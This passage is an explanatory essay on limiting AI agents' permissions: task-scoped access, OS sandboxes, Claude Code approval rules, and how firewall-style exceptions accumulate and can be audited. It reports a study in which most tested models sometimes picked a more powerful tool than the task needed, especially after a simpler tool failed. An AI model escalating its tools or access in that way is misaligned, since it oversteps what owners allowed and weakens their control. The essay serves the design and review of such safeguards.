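*Lingering Authority* (2026) ties each permission to the part of a task that needs it. In its example, a programming agent briefly needs a second file to pass on a new setting. The agent gets access to the file when it reaches that step and loses it afterwards, so a later attempt to use the old permission fails. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them or let them expire.

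Owners cannot rely on the model to choose the least powerful tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models, and most of them sometimes chose a more powerful tool than the task required. This happened much more often after a simpler tool had failed.

A sandbox limits general-purpose tools such as a shell by having the operating system restrict which files and network addresses the agent's programs can use, whatever commands they run. A new tool inside the sandbox gets no more access than the old ones. But the agent can still delete anything the sandbox lets it change, and if the sandbox contains the password to a live database and allows a connection to it, the agent can change the database too.

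Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenCode and Hermes have no operating-system-level sandbox. OpenCode also allows most actions inside the project folder by default.

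### How exceptions accumulate

All of these limits need upkeep. A plant that installs a new pump needs a new filter rule, and a programmer who starts using a new service has to open the sandbox to it. Commercial pressure shifts from the vendor's command list to whoever writes the policy, and that person hears about every refusal but rarely about an exception that is too broad. But an exception in one plant's filter affects only that plant, whereas a vendor may ship a new command to every customer.

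Firewalls have the longest record of what happens to such policies. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) examined 84 rule sets that companies had used between 2003 and 2005 for 36 common errors. More complex rule sets tended to have more errors. In 42% of the firewalls, the rules let outside traffic reach Microsoft services that internet worms were known to exploit. Rule sets on newer firewall software did not have noticeably fewer errors. The sample probably overstates the problem because the companies had bought software to audit their rules, some because the rules had become hard to manage.

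Wool compared different firewalls but did not track any of them over time. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) describes a firewall that grew by more than 40%, from 2,800 rules in 2013 to about 4,000 in 2014. *Directed Security Policies* (2014) describes a university department's firewall with about 2,983 rules, which generally protected internal machines from outside access but had "many exceptions". Neither work counts how many rules were exceptions, and a growing network needs more rules anyway. There is therefore better evidence that rule sets grow and become error-prone than that requests for exceptions are the cause.

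The best figures for agents, such as the share of Claude Code users who have exempted shell commands from approval, cover only a single point in time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, only 22.4% said they refuse to give blanket permission. Nobody seems to have published data on how a group of agent permission files changed over time, so it is unclear whether users ever remove old rules.

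How Claude Code applies its rules can also make an exception wider than the user intended. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a rule that denies a command always overrides one that allows it. If a team has blocked every command for Amazon's cloud service, a user cannot exempt only the one that lists stored files. The team has to replace the broad block with narrower ones, and any harmful command they forget is no longer blocked. In auto mode, users can write exceptions to the blocking rules. Anthropic supplies a short default list that includes installing software the project already declares.

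### Reviewing the exceptions

The best reply to this objection is that a recorded exception can be reviewed. A filter rule specifies which computer may send which function code to which addresses, so an auditor can ask whether the plant still needs it. The Modbus list contains nothing comparable for an auditor to review for code 90.

Some of this review can be automated. *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (2019) presents algorithms for finding and removing firewall rules that never take effect because earlier rules cover the same traffic. Progent's solver can show whether a proposed change widens a policy, so a reviewer could skip the 94% of updates that only narrow it or leave it unchanged. Neither method can show whether a rule that takes effect still serves a purpose.

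*Aletheia* (2026) tests whether a coding agent needs each of its permissions by removing them one at a time in a sandbox. A plant owner can't safely do the same to a running controller, but can log how often a rule applies. *Provably Secure Networks* reports that a suspicious firewall rule matched no traffic for months, and concludes that the administrator could remove it. A rule that engineers need only for the yearly shutdown would also match no traffic for most of the year, so the owner also needs a record of why someone added each rule.

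The record helps only if a reviewer can find it. Claude Code keeps a team's shared rules in a file that colleagues can review along with the program's code. It saves each user's approvals in a separate, unshared local file, so colleagues are least likely to see the exceptions people grant while working.
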